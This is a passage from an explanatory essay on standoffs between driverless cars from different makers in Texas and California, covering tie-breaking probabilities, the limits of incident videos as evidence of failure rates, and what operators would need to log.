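- Exactly one car starts with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.
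- Both start with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.
- Neither starts with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

The wait then lasts about 2.8 seconds (1/0.36) on average, and 89% of the time it ends with only one car moving. If both cars instead waited for the same fixed time, they would always start together.

Like copies of a language model, identical cars can avoid the tie if something distinguishes them. On a hill, the rule "the car going uphill goes first" would be enough, and a single maker could install it in every car it runs. A signal that both cars give in the same way doesn't help. Landymore mentions Waymos that honk all night in parking lots as they struggle to squeeze past each other, but if both cars honk, the honking doesn't determine which of them should move.

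Some apparent standoffs may have nothing to do with coordination. Zhou also describes six Waymos that blocked a San Francisco on-ramp in April 2024. Human drivers had to move traffic cones to get past the cars, and the cones are at least as likely to have caused the blockage as the Waymos' responses to each other.

### Cars from different makers

Driverless cars from different makers now meet much more often, at least in Texas. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in the state in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November. Waymo added 771 in six months. If the cars all drove at random around one area, the number of meetings between a Tesla and a Waymo would be proportional to the product of the two fleet sizes, so Tesla's growth alone would multiply it by about 36. The true increase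 is probably different, because the cars are spread over several cities and some may not be in service. With more meetings, people would film more standoffs even if the same share of meetings went wrong.

Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, points out that developers trained robotaxis (driverless taxis) to cope with erratic human drivers, but other robotaxis are erratic in different ways. His example is a meeting in Austin between a Waymo, a Cybercab (Tesla's two-seat robotaxi) and a car from Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon. 610 KONA's *3 Austin Texas Cybercabs “Fight” for Position on Busy Street* dates the meeting to 25 October 2026.

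According to 世界新聞網's *誰會讓路？*, a Chinese-language news report, a Cybercab, a Waymo and a Zoox met on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. The Cybercab was stuck behind a parked car. The Waymo, heading the same way, had taken the middle of the road and came face to face with the Zoox. The Zoox slowly backed up until a parked car blocked it. The Waymo kept creeping forward, although it apparently had room to drive past. The video ends before the cars get free.

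The cars' habits may have clashed, with the Zoox reversing to let the Waymo past while the Waymo treated the empty road ahead as its own lane. But one viewer suggested that the Waymo had mistaken the front of the Zoox for its back and treated it as a car to follow in traffic. In that case, the Waymo made a perception error that a shared rule about who yields would not have prevented. It is also uncertain which car reversed, since another Chinese-language report, 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), says the Cybercab did. That report attributes the standoff to the makers' separate algorithms and the cars' inability to communicate across brands. Neither report quotes any of the three companies.

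A week or so later, a Cybercab in Austin ended up between two Waymos, one facing it head-on and the other right behind it. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) relies on posts and photographs by the Cybercab's passenger, who wrote that the Waymo in front had turned into the wrong lane. If so, the encounter began with a driving error, and the coordination problem of which car should back away came afterwards.

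Tesla has also published clips of successful meetings, which it has an interest in showing. Infobae's *En video* (2026) describes these clips, which accompanied a safety report. In one, a Tesla robotaxi stops in its lane while a Waymo swings wide through a turn and partly enters that lane. In another, filmed at night, a Tesla brakes for a car from a third company, Avride, that pulls in too close from the right.

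Braking for anything in the way is a good rule because it works regardless of who made the other car, but it produces a standoff if two cars both stop for each other. Makers can change how readily their cars yield. Landymore cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Waymo had adjusted its software to drive more aggressively. Such a change should shorten encounters with very cautious cars but could cause more conflicts with assertive ones.

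### Software agents

Agents that trade, schedule meetings or write code are easier to study than cars in one respect, because a program can store every message and action. But many of their encounters are not really first meetings. If two companies have already agreed on a message format and on which agent acts first, they have solved part of the coordination problem in advance. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reported that working systems of many advanced agents were rare in 2025 and often tightly controlled, as in automated warehouses. A warehouse's operator can set the right of way for every robot.

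Useful evidence would come from agents that have different developers, no agreed protocol, and a task they could divide in at least two workable ways. Two coding agents, for example, might both rewrite the same file or each leave it for the other. A researcher could then pair each agent with a copy of itself on the same task. If an agent also fails to coordinate with its copy, differences between the developers' conventions can't fully explain the failure.

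Agents that can talk to each other can still fail to coordinate when they first meet. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that they also need to connect their words to actions in the same way, which is harder if their developers gave them different tools. For example, if two scheduling agents agree on nine o'clock, but one calendar uses local time and the other uses Greenwich time, their users will miss each other.

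### Why incident reports don't give a failure rate

Suppose driverless cars meet N times in situations where one has to yield, a share f of those meetings fail, and a share c of the failures are filmed and published. The expected number of videos is then N × f × c. The table shows the failure rate f estimated from three videos, for different assumed values of N and c.

| Meetings | Share of failures filmed | Failure rate |
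|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.003% |

The same three videos are consistent with failure rates that differ by a factor of a thousand. Few people would film two cars passing each other smoothly, so the videos provide almost no information about N.

Official records offer little evidence of how automated vehicles behave when they meet each other. Waymo reported more than 1,400 crashes to the American road safety regulator between July 2021 and November 2025, but according to Zhou, the data do not distinguish crashes with human drivers from crashes with other automated vehicles. A standoff without contact doesn't count as a crash. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to write a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and Centrum.cz reports that the manufacturer must normally pass it to the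 state within 72 hours. The notice records the violation, time, place and number plate. However, two cars that wait for each other may not have broken any rule, and a notice about one car doesn't have to identify the other.

A robotaxi can also stall for reasons unrelated to meeting another one. In March 2026, residents of Culver City, California, complained that Waymos kept getting stuck while turning right at one junction. FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* mentions no other robotaxi in the way, and the cause was unclear. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports that a woman spent 50 minutes behind two Waymos at a traffic light before calling the police. Either a failure to coordinate or one faulty car with the other queuing behind it could explain that stall.

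Human staff can also influence a car's choices without bystanders knowing. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker for help. The worker gave it wrong information, and the car then drove past the bus, according to Centrum.cz's account of a federal investigation.

### What operators would need to log

To estimate a failure rate, operators would first need a common definition of a meeting, such as any encounter in which two automated vehicles could not both continue as planned. For each meeting, they would need to record:

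- the maker and software version of both cars;
- what each car detected, and how likely it thought each possible move by the other was;
- each car's first move, its later moves and any signals it gave;
- any advice from remote staff;
- how long the cars took to get clear, and whether they touched.

Logs would have to record successful meetings in the same detail as failures. The software version matters because makers change their cars in response to incidents. After the San Francisco contact, Waymo said it learns from such situations, according to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. So two cars that have never met may run software that their makers have already adjusted to each other's fleets.

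Records of what each car detected and expected would help separate the possible causes.

| Possible cause | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Incompatible habits | Each car detected the other correctly but expected the wrong move |
| Faulty perception | At least one car had the other's position or direction wrong |
| Too much caution | A car had room and a correct prediction, but still waited |
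| Remote staff | A person's advice changed what the car did |

If the Waymo in the three-way meeting did mistake the front of the Zoox for its back, the Waymo's records would show the Zoox facing away from it. Researchers could also use probabilities recorded before the first move to score the cars' forecasts of one another, which they can't do from video.

Operators would need the same records for meetings with human drivers, for comparison. If a maker's cars stalled in 2% of narrow-street meetings with other makers' cars and in 2% of similar meetings with human drivers, the stalls would not be evidence that self-driving cars have particular trouble with each other.

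Measuring a low failure rate requires many records. If n independent meetings all succeed, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Showing that fewer than one meeting in a thousand fails would therefore take about 3,000 meetings without a failure, for each pair of makers and each kind of situation. The makers would also have to match their records of the same meeting, because each car's log contains only its own detections and predictions.
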